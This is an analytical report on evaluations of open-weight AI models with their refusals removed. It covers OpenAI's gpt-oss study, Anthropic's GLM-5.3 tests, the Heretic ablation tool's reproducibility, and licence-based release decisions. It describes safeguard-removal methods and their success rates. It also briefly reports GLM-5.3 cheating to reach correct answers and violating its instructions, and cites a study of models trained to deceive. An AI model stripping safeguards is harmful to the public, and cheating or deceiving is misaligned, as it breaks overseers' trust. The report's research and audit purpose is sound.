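OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss model with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that it had not altered in the same way. Those models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the study is more likely to overstate than understate how much gpt-oss added to the danger from open-weight models. Because this weakness biases the study against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes the conclusion more credible.

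### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

OpenAI's results supported releasing its own model, and Anthropic's raised concerns about a cheaper competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic does not release its weights and benefits commercially if people decide closed models are safer. Anthropic's concern may still be genuine, but both companies reported results that suited their interests, so it matters whether anyone else can test their claims.

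Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, with the 100% figure coming from the edited version. They also report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that, in a separate measurement, editing reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%.

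An edited model that complies every time in one test and refuses up to 12% of requests in another looks inconsistent. Part of the explanation may be chance, because Anthropic ran only 50 trials of each technique. A model that refuses 2% of requests would comply in all 50 trials with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or about one time in three.

For a model that refuses 12% of requests, the probability is below 1 in 500. The two tests therefore probably contained different kinds of requests, but readers would need a label for each response and some description of the requests to check this.

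Published counts are useful even without the model. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits of known browser flaws in 410 attempts, a 12% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, produced 56 in 410, or 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap that small, which a reader can work out from the counts but not from the percentages alone.

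The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and gave it 61.1% on the same benchmark. Vonk explains that CAISI awarded partial credit and took the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The security firm Irregular evaluated the model too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

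Neither organisation needed Anthropic's edited copy to study what GLM-5.3 can do, because Z.ai had published the original. Outsiders can also test Anthropic's general claim that the safeguards are easy to remove, since modified versions appeared within days of the release. As with the 2023 study of Llama 2, the exact refusal rates are harder to check. If another edited version refused 20% of harmful requests, the reason might only be that someone had edited it less thoroughly.

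### Responses too dangerous to publish

Tech Against Terrorism had a stronger reason than Fafuła to keep its evidence private. Its benchmark produced nearly 2,500 responses to questions based on how terrorists use AI, and about a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search easily finds.

The two edited models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each of the 27 models answered about the same number of questions, each figure is based on roughly 90 responses, and the 89% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Full refusals made up 57% of all responses, so the difference between edited and ordinary models is far too large to be due to chance. The exact figures for the two edited models are less certain, and outsiders cannot retest these models because the announcement doesn't name them.

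The organisation could still publish a label for each response, as Young did. Readers could then check results such as the rise in compliance from 17% to 42% when the same request was presented as research.

Readers could not tell from labels whether the graders were right. In 15% of cases a model began by refusing and then supplied the material, so a program that searched for refusal phrases would probably have miscounted these cases. The main finding depends even more on judgement, because a grader has to decide whether a response is more useful than a web search.

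### Outside evaluators under agreement

The main objection to these practices is that a laboratory can make a claim about risk that nobody else can test. This objection largely does not apply to Fafuła's study and has limited force against Anthropic's general claim about GLM-5.3. It is strongest against OpenAI, which used evidence from a private model to support releasing a public one.

A laboratory can answer the objection by letting chosen outsiders test the private model under an agreement. OpenAI did this in part, working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, to run four further sets of biology questions. On average, the altered versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues also thank METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for feedback.

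SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible, while the hacking results come mainly from OpenAI's own tests. However, OpenAI chose SecureBio and ran the biology tests jointly with it, which is a weaker check than having an evaluator decide alone what to test and publish. An agreement is more convincing if it lets the evaluator publish an unfavourable result without the laboratory's approval.

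Results from private testing also become outdated. SecureBio's comparison omits two competing open-weight models that came out after it finished its analysis. SecureBio can add later models by giving them the same questions, but if researchers devise a better test of biological skill, only OpenAI can run it on the altered gpt-oss or allow someone else to.

A laboratory could publish a checksum of the weights it keeps, so that an evaluator who later got access could confirm that the model was the one in the paper and not a weaker substitute. Publishing the checksum would take a few minutes and would not help attackers.

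When a study informs a decision to release a model, outside testing is most useful before the weights go online. SecureBio's analysis came early enough to influence OpenAI's decision. If an evaluator had found a serious error after the release, OpenAI could have corrected the paper but not recalled the weights.

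## The Heretic tool's run records: how far a shared configuration reproduces a result

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their edited models private, so an outsider could check the exact figures only by rebuilding a model from detailed instructions. Heretic is a public tool that automates safety removal. Version 1.3, released in May 2026, added an option to publish such instructions, called a run record, with the edited model. The record is meant to let someone else regenerate a "byte-for-byte identical" model, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). The tool's maintainer presented the feature as a fix for users who could not match other people's low refusal counts on their own machines.

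If run records worked perfectly, a researcher could withhold a 54-gigabyte edited model and others could still check every figure. Young's November 2026 comparison, made with a later version of Heretic, includes measurements that test this. It covers ten original models, in five pairs of an older and a newer release, and their 42 main edited versions.

### What a record contains

Heretic tries many candidate edits, scores each one and keeps a log. The record contains four kinds of material.

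| Material | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The choices the author made for the run | Whether other reasonable choices would have changed the result |
| Search log | How each candidate scored and which one the author picked | Which requests each candidate refused, because the log holds only totals |
| Software list, with details of the hardware | The conditions of the run | Whether another machine would produce the same model |
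| Checksums of the weights | Whether a rebuilt or downloaded file matches the original exactly | How the model behaves, or how far a file that fails to match differs |

The search log helps guard against cherry-picking. If an author claims to have chosen a candidate by a fixed rule, a reader can apply that rule to the log and check whether it selects the same candidate.

Software engineers have a strict standard for this kind of rebuild. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* counts a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. The software's authors decide which features of the environment matter. If the graphics processor is one of them, only people with the same type of processor can check whether the build is reproducible.

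A shared configuration can reproduce a result on a single machine. Young first tested the ten edited versions of the two smallest models from local copies, then rebuilt each one for publication. The checksums of all ten rebuilt versions matched those of the local copies.

A record can still be incomplete or wrong. Young's configurations did not fix the version of the prompt data, so a later change to that data could change the results of a re-run. The run records from the rented servers list the public version of Heretic even for runs that loaded a modified copy, and the correct version appears only in separate files. Young published no Heretic record with the models for three of the six editing methods, because the public tool cannot run those methods. AutoKaam reports that Heretic asks before uploading a record, so many edited models may have none.

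### What a second random seed changed

Heretic's search starts from random guesses and then concentrates on the kinds of edit that scored well. A number called the random seed fixes the sequence of guesses, so two runs with the same seed start with the same ones. A different seed can lead the search to a different edit.

Young ran ten searches on the two smallest models and repeated all ten with a second seed. The residual refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. The test used 972 harmful requests, so the median change is about 91 responses and the largest is about 245.

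The usual margin of error for these refusal rates is at most about 3 percentage points either way. It covers chance variation in which requests were tested but not in the search, so testing more requests would not have made the results of two searches agree.

In three of the repeats, the computer ran out of memory and Heretic had to process the requests in smaller batches, so batch size differed as well as the seed. Without those three, the standard deviation between runs (their typical spread) falls from 9.2 points to 7.2, which is still large.

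With the first seed, one method left the newer small Qwen model refusing 18.9% of requests and the older one 4.7%. This gap of 14.2 percentage points suggested that the newer model was harder to edit, but with the second seed the gap was 0.0. A reader who repeated the first run exactly would have found the same 14.2-point gap and might have taken it as confirmation that the newer model was harder to edit.

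Young used the repeats to estimate how large a gap has to be before luck in the search becomes an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation of a single run, before rounding, was 9.15 points. A gap between two models depends on two runs, so it varies more:

9.15 × √2 ≈ 12.9 points.

Young treated a gap as larger than run-to-run noise if it was more than twice this figure, or about 25.9 points. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons between larger models exceeded that threshold. Only one gap is larger than the noise if we assume, plausibly, that runs vary less when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing. Both calculations use the spread from the two small models, because Young ran the larger ones with a single seed.

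The run record is still useful for rebuilding one model, because it fixes the seed. Broader claims, such as that one method works better than another or that newer models resist editing, need runs with several seeds, even if the record of one run is perfect. If the runs are independent, averaging five would reduce the standard deviation from 9.15 points to about 4.1 (9.15 ÷ √5).

### Rebuilding a model on another machine

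Young also compared the refusal counts of candidates during the search with those of the 46 finished models built from them, using the same 100 harmful requests. The two counts were within 2 refusals of each other for 37 of the models.

Drift was clearest with one method, which fits its edit by numerical optimisation, so rebuilding a model means repeating the fitting. Young rebuilt four of the larger models on a different type of graphics processor from the one used for the search, and another four on the same type. In the first group, refusals rose in three models and fell in one, by 5 to 9 in 100. In the second group, they changed by at most 2 in 100.

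Eight models are few, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. There are 70 ways to choose four models from eight, so if the four large drifts had fallen at random, they would have hit exactly the four models rebuilt elsewhere with a probability of

1/70 ≈ 0.014.

A two-sided test, which also counts the opposite pattern, doubles this probability to about 0.029, the figure Young reports. For the other methods, the number of refusals changed by more than 2 in 3 of 14 models rebuilt elsewhere and 1 of 14 rebuilt on the original machine. Chance could easily produce this difference.

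Different processors can round intermediate results differently, and repeated fitting may magnify these small differences. Young did not isolate the cause, but a change of scoring machine alone does not explain why only four of the eight models drifted far, since all eight went through the second scoring on the same machine.

Results sometimes differed on the original machine too. A small Qwen model edited by another method went from 30 refusals to 37, although the search, the rebuild and both scorings ran on one workstation. During the search, Heretic scores the original model with the edit applied on top, whereas the finished file has the edit merged into the weights. The refusal count in a search log may therefore differ from the published model's count, even when a rebuild matches that model exactly.

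Users have described larger discrepancies. Young cites an unreviewed practitioner report on Heretic's project page in which the same candidate gave 52 refusals on one machine and 11 on another.

Even identical weights can give different results. When Heretic saved the edited Gemma 2 models, a software library dropped one line from a settings file. The line controls how the program does part of the model's calculation. One model refused 74 of 100 requests during the search, but only 52 when Young loaded it without that line. With the line restored, the count returned to 74. A checksum of the weights could not have revealed the fault, because the weights were correct.

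### A model card that reported no refusals

The group heretic-org published an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B with a model card (the publisher's description of the model) that reported 0 refusals in 100 requests. Young used the same method with the same default settings and got 59 refusals. That run had been interrupted and resumed, so Young repeated it from the beginning to check whether the interruption was the cause, and got 63.

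The 0 comes from an unreviewed practitioner report, while Young measured the 59 and 63. Young's measurements don't prove the card wrong, because Young never re-ran the candidate behind it. The group may have had a luckier search, or the same settings may have produced a different edit on its computer.

Young tested the group's published model on the 972 requests that were not used in the search. It refused 26.4% of them, compared with 40.4% for Young's own version. The group's edit therefore removed refusals more thoroughly than Young's, but many remained.

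Both figures for the group's model could be correct. A search picks the candidate that scores best on its own 100 requests, so the winning score tends to be better than the same candidate would get on new requests. The two tests also counted refusals differently. Repeating the group's exact candidate, which Young leaves for future work, would show how much of the gap comes from the search.

### Keyword counts and automatic judges

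Heretic counts a response as a refusal when its beginning contains any of a list of stock phrases. Young also used WildGuard, a language model trained to label responses as refusals or harmful answers. The same program applied both measures to the same stored responses from 42 edited models, so any difference between the results comes only from how refusals were counted.

| Measure | Responses counted as refusals |
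|---|---|
| Keywords in the first 100 tokens | 32.0% |
| Keywords in the first 256 tokens | 36.0% |
| Keywords in the full response, up to 512 tokens | 39.9% |
| WildGuard on the full response | 31.5% |

The keyword count rises with the length of the text because edited models often answer a request and then add a warning near the end. The warning contains a phrase from the keyword list, which raises the count even though WildGuard classifies the response as an answer.

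The averages in the first and last rows are almost identical, but for a typical edited model the two measures differed by 7 points, in either direction. A second team that rebuilt a model perfectly but used a different measure could easily conclude that the rebuild had failed.

An earlier unreviewed practitioner report had suggested a much larger undercount, with keyword matching finding 3 to 5 refusals in 100 where an automatic judge found more than 33. Young expected to see the same gap but, on average, did not.

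Nobody checked the labels in Young's study by hand, so the study doesn't show which measure was right when they disagreed. Young cites another study that compared such measures with human labels, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and the best specially trained judges about 0.81. An automatic judge is probably a better choice than keyword matching, but it also makes mistakes, and may make more on edited models, whose responses differ from those it was trained on.

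The choice of test can even reverse a conclusion. These are the results for the two Gemma models edited by the optimisation-based method:

| Test | Older Gemma | Newer Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword count during the search | 16 in 100 | 28 in 100 |
| Keyword count for the rebuilt model, same requests | 21 in 100 | 21 in 100 |
| WildGuard, 972 other requests | 26.6% | 0.6% |

The newer model appears harder to edit in the first row, equally hard in the second and far easier in the third. The third row differs from the others in both the requests and the measure, so the table cannot show which mattered more. The choice of requests can make a large difference. Across the methods that remove a refusal direction, the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on four public test collections.

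A run record therefore has to cover the scoring as well as the editing. It should identify the requests, the judge and its version, and how much of each response the judge read. Young recorded the exact version of each judge and published labels for every response, which a second team could use to see which answers had changed.

Even a complete scoring record measures only how often a model refuses, which only partly indicates how harmful its responses are. When WildGuard did not count a response from the larger edited models as a refusal, a second classifier judged it harmful 75.1% of the time. The remaining responses included some that gave little or no dangerous help.

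### Claims that a safeguard lasts

Research on defences is also sensitive to set-up. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a way to train models so that tampering does not easily undo their safeguards, and reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks it considered. A defence that withstands the attacks in one paper may still fail against a slightly different attack.

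Qi, Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. According to Young's summary of this line of work, small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse a claim that a safeguard is durable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) continues the criticism.

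Changing the type of attack can matter just as much. For example, ablation can defeat safeguards built to withstand further training. In tests cited by Young on a Llama 3.1 model, the best of 96 simple ablations succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against such safeguards, compared with 99% on an undefended model.

In Young's results, the simplest method had no useful effect on the newer Gemma model, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimisation-based method reduced the same model's refusals to 0.6%. A developer that tried only the first method could have wrongly announced that the model resisted ablation, while still publishing a run record that let others reproduce the result perfectly.

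A single stronger attack would disprove a claim of durability, just as it would disprove OpenAI's worst-case estimate. A record of a failed attack is therefore most useful as a starting point for stronger attacks.

For audits, Young recommends at least two kinds of editing method, two seeds for each, requests from more than one source and two automatic judges. People should also label a sample of the responses on which the judges disagree. These steps take more work than re-running one configuration, but they address the sources of variation that a re-run does not.

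### Exact checks and rough copies

A run record can be too imprecise to verify a result and still be good enough for misuse. A drift from 16 refusals to 21 can spoil a comparison between two models, but a person looking for harmful answers would hardly notice it.

If the record meets the byte-for-byte standard, anyone with the original model and suitable hardware can use it to produce the edited weights. Withholding those weights then gives little more protection than withholding them when the refusal direction is public.

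A run record adds more danger when the result is harder to get without it. Heretic is public and automates the search. For the larger models, Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based method, on a single data-centre graphics processor. For an ordinary result, the record saves someone misusing it about an hour of computing, and most of the risk comes from the public tool and the original weights.

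The record matters more when a search was unusually lucky. If one run reaches 0 refusals where others end near 60, its record gives a misuser something that the tool alone may not provide. Other researchers also have the most reason to doubt such a result, so they need its record most. The same applies to an edit made with a new method that no public tool contains.

A researcher could publish only the software list, the scoring details, the labels, the checksums and the totals from the search log. Readers could then redo the statistics and look for signs of cherry-picking. Without the settings of the chosen edit, they could not rebuild the exact model and would miss a fault like the lost line in the Gemma 2 settings file.

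For claims about a method, other teams may not need the original model at all. Suppose two teams each run the same method with five seeds and compare their averages. With the spread that Young measured, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of

9.15 × √(2/5) ≈ 5.8 points,

so the teams should usually agree to within about 12 points, compared with about 26 for single runs. This would confirm a large effect without anyone publishing edited weights, though it could not settle a difference of a few points.

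Testing a claim about one edited model, such as the card's 0 refusals in 100, still requires the edited weights themselves and their settings files. A rebuild on another machine may deviate from the original by more than the difference in question.

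## A November 2026 study that sorted its models by licence

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested whether refusals are harder to remove from newer open-weight models than from older ones, and found no consistent pattern. The study produced dozens of edited models, and Young chose which to publish based largely on the licences of the original models.

### Counting the release

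Young edited eight larger models with four methods each and two small models with five, which gives

8 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 42 main edited versions.

Four extra versions, made to check one of the methods, bring the total to 46. The originals include two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that also publishes its training data.

| Original models | Licence | Edited versions | Access |
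|---|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen models | Apache-2.0 | 18 | Public |
| Gemma 4 | Apache-2.0 | 5 | Public |
| OLMo 3.1 | Apache-2.0 | 5 | Public |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Apache-2.0 | 4 | Public |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | Mistral Research Licence | 4 | Public |
| OLMo 2 | Apache-2.0 | 5 | Gated, with automatic approval |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma Terms of Use | 5 | Withheld |

The public rows add up to 36, and the gated and withheld versions make up the other ten. Young's paper sometimes refers to 46 "released" models, but that figure includes the five withheld Gemma 2 versions, so other people can download 41.

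Young made and tested ten more models by repeating the small-model searches with a second random seed, but did not release them, although they come from Qwen models whose Apache-2.0 licence allows it. Young used these ten models to estimate how much results vary from run to run. Outsiders can check that estimate only from the published labels or by running the searches again.

Young read the licence texts on 8 November 2026 and made the Gemma 2 versions private the next day. They had apparently been public until then, because Young tested the larger models by uploading each one and downloading the published copy. This ensured that the published weights were the ones tested, but it also put publication before the licence check. Anyone who found the Gemma 2 versions while they were public could have downloaded and kept them.

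### Apache-2.0 and the Mistral Research Licence

Apache-2.0 was the easiest licence to apply, and it covers the original models for 37 of the 46 versions. Young cites Section 4 of the licence, on redistributing modified works, and finds no restriction on use there.

The OLMo model cards also describe the models as "intended for research and educational use" under Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines. Young points out that the guidelines do not restrict use solely for scientific research, which covers Young's own work but not everyone who might download the edited models. If Chae and colleagues are right that Apache-2.0 overrides policies developers publish alongside it, the guidelines have little legal force.

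The Mistral Research Licence is narrower. Section 2.3 allows people to distribute their own modified versions if they include prominent notices of the change, and Section 3.2 limits those versions to research use. Young found nothing in the licence about safety behaviour and concluded that it allows release for non-commercial research.

A company that put the original Mistral-Small-2409 into a customer-service product would therefore breach the licence, but a researcher who published a version with its refusals removed would not. The restriction protects Mistral's business and has little to do with how dangerous a modified version is. The restriction also depends on downloaders respecting the research limit, because anyone can download the four edited versions.

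### What counts as a safety filter

Google allows people to distribute modified Gemma 2 models under Section 3.1 of its terms, but Section 3.2 forbids the uses listed in the separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). These include "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Neither document defines a safety filter.

Young thought that, on a plain reading, the clause might cover the removal of trained refusals. Young withheld the models because Young could not say that Google permits redistribution, but did not conclude that Google forbids it.

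There is a reasonable argument for a narrower reading, because in ordinary usage a filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers. Refusal training changes the model itself, and a downloaded copy of Gemma 2 has no separate screening program to circumvent. But under this reading the clause would have very little effect on people who run the weights on their own computers, and refusal training serves much the same purpose as a filter.

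The clause also forbids intentionally driving a Gemma model to act against the policy, which bans generating malware and instructions for making illegal substances. Someone who edits a model and then tests whether it will comply with requests for such material could breach this part of the clause, however "safety filters" is interpreted.

Google lists the clause on safety filters under the heading "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". A researcher could argue that the heading limits the clause to malicious attempts. Google could answer that the list defines which activities count as dangerous. The policy's separate ban on sexually explicit content helps Google's case, because it makes an exception for scientific and educational work and the clause on safety filters does not.

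If the broad reading is correct, withholding the models does not fully solve the problem. The policy restricts what people use Gemma for, so making and testing the five edited versions may already have breached it. The same heading also covers people who "facilitate" these activities, so a strict reader could also object to Young publishing the configuration of every run, including those on Gemma 2.

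However, the broadest reading of the policy would forbid much ordinary safety testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Google is unlikely to want that, which is a reason to doubt this reading, but a researcher who relies on this argument is guessing at the company's intentions.

Restricting access to approved applicants would not have removed the doubt, because Google defines distribution as any sharing of Gemma or a derivative with a third party. Sending a copy to one approved applicant therefore raises the same question as posting it publicly. If Google decided that someone had breached the terms, it could end the agreement, and that person would have to delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. This could set back a researcher with several Gemma projects even if no court ever considered the case.

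### Why Gemma 4 had the opposite outcome

Google called the first Gemma models "open models" when it released them. Its *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explained that such models have freely accessible weights but may not be released under an open-source licence. Google later released Gemma 2 under its own terms.

Google switched to the Apache-2.0 licence for Gemma 4 in 2026. It presented the change as a response to developer feedback in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, and said in a post on its open-source blog, *Gemma 4* (2026), that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

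The change did not apply to earlier models. Google still lists them under the old terms and refers readers to a separate licence for Gemma 4. Young therefore had to treat two Google models differently, making all five edited versions of Gemma 4 public and keeping all five of Gemma 2 private, although the edits were of the same kind.

Google said it made the change for clarity and for developers' convenience. Neither reason implies that an edited Gemma 4 is safer to publish than an edited Gemma 2, and Young's measurements suggest that it is not. The edited Gemma 2 that refused least refused 259 of 972 harmful requests, while the corresponding version of Gemma 4 refused 6.

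The Gemma 4 version was also much more capable. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it answered 85.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the Gemma 2 version. On a programming test, the scores were 86.0% and 76.8%. Young published the stronger model but kept the weaker, more reluctant one private because of the licence.

### Whether an edited version was already public

Young also considered whether someone else had already published an edited version of each original model. Young found one on Hugging Face for nine of the ten originals. The exception was OLMo 2, so Young gated access to its five edited versions.

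Young claims only that comparable models are already available, not that they are equally effective. If the existing models still refused most harmful requests, a new one that refused almost none could make a real difference to someone looking for harmful answers.

Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, based on five of the originals. Four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same original. For Qwen3.8-27B, one public model refused 1.4% of harmful requests, and Young's best refused 14.0%. For OLMo 3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. On average, these public models scored within a point of the originals on tests of ability.

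Young's versions of Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3.1 therefore gave people who wanted a model without refusals little they did not already have. The evidence for this is weaker for the four original models whose existing edited versions Young did not test. These are Gemma 2 and three others that account for 14 of the 36 public models. Young knew that alternatives to those 14 existed but not how well they worked.

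The two exceptions seem to be the wrong way round if we consider only what each release would add. Young withheld all five edited Gemma 2 models, although other edited versions were already public and five more would have changed little. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can get the five edited OLMo 2 models, which appear to be the first published. Young acknowledges that the gate on these models records who downloads them but does not limit who can.

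Young gave the two tests different weight. Doubt about the licence was enough to stop a release, while the lack of an existing edited version only led Young to keep a record of downloads. A researcher more concerned about misuse than about the licence might have made both decisions differently. The OLMo 2 decision is still defensible, because Heretic is public and anyone who wanted an edited OLMo 2 could use it to make one.

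### Use restrictions on top of Apache-2.0

Young released the edited versions of Apache-licensed models under Apache-2.0, but added use restrictions from OpenRAIL++ that the originals do not have. OpenRAIL++ belongs to a family of licences that let people share and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses.

Apache-2.0 allows this in principle, since people who modify an Apache-licensed work may offer their modifications, or the whole modified work, under additional terms. Google gives the same permission in its Gemma terms, provided the new terms do not conflict with its own.

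Young is in a stronger position than Alibaba, which has a separate usage policy for Qwen, because Young is restricting new files that Young made. But Young also says that the models keep the licence of their original, so users have a licence with no limits on use as well as separate restrictions. Someone accused of breaking the restrictions could say they relied on the licence.

It is also unclear whether Young owns anything that a licence could protect. Nearly all the weights in an edited model come from the original developer, and an automated search produced the changes. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright in model weights, the restrictions can work only as a contract, and it is hard to show that someone agreed to a contract by downloading a public file without signing in. The OLMo 2 gate at least identifies who downloaded the models.

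Even if the restrictions bind everyone who downloads Young's files, they are easy to avoid. A person can get the original model from its developer under plain Apache-2.0 and edit it with Young's published settings. Because that person has never used Young's modified model, they have no reason to accept its terms.

The restrictions also do not cover Young's modified copy of Heretic, the program that removes refusals. Heretic's licence, AGPL-3.0, requires people who distribute modified versions to use the same licence and does not allow them to forbid particular uses. Young released the other code and the data, including the table of labels, under OpenRAIL++, which restricts harmful use.

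The added terms still show users what Young considers acceptable, and they could support a request to Hugging Face to remove a copy that someone is using for harm. They will not stop a person who intends to break the law anyway. Young accepts this, writing that a licence states the permitted use but "is not a technical control".

### Why Young released weights as well as settings

Young had already published settings and logs, so releasing the weights needed further justification. Young argued that rebuilding a model from its settings does not always reproduce it, and that people developing defences and detectors need fixed models for testing.

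The first reason is strongest for the ten versions made with the optimisation-based method, because some drifted noticeably when Young rebuilt them on another machine. It is weaker for the other 36, since 31 of them had refusal counts within two of those from the search. A narrower release could have included weights only for methods whose versions are hard to rebuild, although 16 of the 36 have no Heretic run record because the public tool cannot make those versions.

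Young's second reason applies to every method, including the ones that worked badly. One public version of Gemma 4 refuses harmful requests about as often as the original. It is useless to anyone who wants harmful answers, but someone building a detector could use it to check whether the detector reacts to the edit or only to a change in behaviour.

It is less clear that defenders need so many models. Someone testing a detector would benefit from a variety of original models and editing methods, but someone testing whether a defence prevents editing would mostly want to start from an unedited model. Young could have published one or two edited versions of each original and offered the rest to researchers on request, though this would have slowed independent checks.

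The release is also less convenient than it could be because its model cards include neither a reference to the paper nor the exact version of the modified software. People who find one of these models on Hugging Face must look elsewhere for the study that measured it before they can compare their results with Young's.

### Labels without responses

Including the originals and the models made by other people, Young tested 74 models on 1,322 prompts each, of which 972 were harmful and the rest harmless:

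74 × 1,322 = 97,828 responses.

Young published the labels that the automatic judges and the keyword search gave these responses, but not the text of the responses. The labels also cover the withheld Gemma 2 versions, so a reader can confirm the counts of 259 and 6 refusals without access to either model.

Other people can download 41 of the models and should be able to recreate most of what the withheld responses contain. Young generated the text without random sampling, so running the same model on the same prompts should produce much the same answers. A second researcher can therefore recreate the evidence and check the judges. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also recreate its responses, or ask it something else.

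Keeping the responses private still makes sense, because a public archive would have given harmful material to people who could not have produced it themselves. Reading an answer takes no skill or equipment, but running a model with 27 billion parameters takes a powerful computer, owned or rented.

For Gemma 2, however, Young withheld both the responses and the weights. Outsiders can rebuild the edited models from the published settings, but they can't compare them with Young's. The edited Gemma 2 models were also the ones with the missing line in a settings file. Young found and corrected the fault, but nobody else can confirm the correction on the models Young measured.

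It also affects the comparison between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. An outsider can remeasure the edited Gemma 4 models using the same files Young tested, but for Gemma 2 must rely on labels or a rebuilt model.

### Two other readings of the Gemma terms

Other researchers have seen no difficulty in the same terms. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026), the paper on the Carnegie Mellon defence against ablation, lists the licences of the main models used and describes the Gemma terms as "permissive, allows research and redistribution".

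The second half of that description is accurate in that Section 3.1 allows redistribution. But the terms are not permissive in the usual sense, because Section 3.2 incorporates a policy that lists forbidden uses. A reader relying on this summary might publish an edited Gemma 2 without knowing that the policy mentions safety filters.

The difference from Young arises partly because Muhamed and colleagues were trying to make refusals harder to remove, and distributing a strengthened Gemma model would not circumvent anything. However, they tested their defence by attacking Gemma 2 and other models with ablation. On the broadest reading of Google's policy, those tests raise the same problem as Young's work.

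In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained several models, including Gemma 2, to give false answers to a "rival" in a simple game, and then tested whether truth probes could still find the truth. A truth probe is a simple classifier meant to read from a model's internal activity whether something is true. Jayabahu avoided the question of redistribution by releasing the code and aggregate results but no weights or adapters.

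Jayabahu reminds anyone who distributes derived models to check the licence terms of the specific original model, and warns against applying one family's obligations to adapters from another. Jayabahu's list shows that terms can differ even within a family. The Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters have Apache-2.0 licences, but the one with 3 billion has a research licence that forbids commercial use. The code for Gemma 2 is under Apache-2.0, but the weights are not.

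Young followed the same principle by checking the licence of each original model separately. None of the 46 models would be public if Young had applied the strictest terms to all of them, and treating them all as Apache-licensed would have left the Gemma 2 versions online.

Jayabahu's approach makes the work harder to check. A reader can redraw the figures from the published summaries, but cannot test the models without retraining them. Jayabahu also says that many software versions were not recorded, so using the same random seed does not guarantee the same numbers. Releasing the adapters would have helped, but the Llama and Gemma adapters would have carried different obligations.

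Within about three months, three papers that used Gemma 2 described or handled its terms in three different ways. None could cite a court decision or a definition from Google. Google could settle much of the uncertainty by stating whether trained refusals count as safety filters and whether research is exempt.

### Licences compared with danger

Young's results can be used to test whether the licences restricted the models that most needed restricting. The table ranks the ten original models by their score on the test of general knowledge and reasoning. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate among the main edited versions of each.

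| Original model | Access to edited versions | Knowledge score of original | Lowest refusal rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | Public | 85.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | Public | 79.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Public | 71.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | Public | 70.6% | 18.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | Public | 64.8% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | Public | 64.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Public | 59.5% | 4.7% |
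| Mistral-Small-2409, 22B | Public | 56.2% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | Gated | 52.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Withheld | 42.8% | 26.6% |

The two models with restricted access have the lowest scores. The withheld model also kept the most refusals after editing, so it appears to be the least useful of the ten to someone seeking harmful help. The Gemma 4 version that refused almost no harmful requests is public, but the Gemma 2 version that still refused 73.8% of them is private.

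A general knowledge score is only a rough guide to danger. A model can do well on academic questions and still be poor at planning an attack, and a refusal rate does not show whether the answers a model does give would help anyone. Still, the edited Gemma 2 seems unlikely to be the main concern on any measure.

Part of the pattern probably comes from the models' release dates. Google and Mistral both released their older model under their own terms and their newer, more capable one under Apache-2.0. If more developers make the same change, researchers who use the licence to decide what to publish will publish more powerful edited models without having judged the risk acceptable.

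The test for an existing edited version may have a similar bias. People are most likely to edit the models they want to use, so capable and popular models quickly get public edited versions. A weaker or less popular model may have none, in which case it is the one that ends up gated.

A researcher still has good reasons to start with the licence. Breaking a licence can have consequences for the researcher and the university, and a licence is much easier to check than a model's danger. Different people applying it also reach similar answers, at least when the wording is clear. Young had no comparable document on danger, and no human had checked the judges' labels.

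But permission from the developer only means that the developer can't object. Google gave up the right to forbid edited versions of Gemma 4 when it chose the Apache-2.0 licence. It didn't judge whether any particular version should be online, and left that decision to whoever made the edit.

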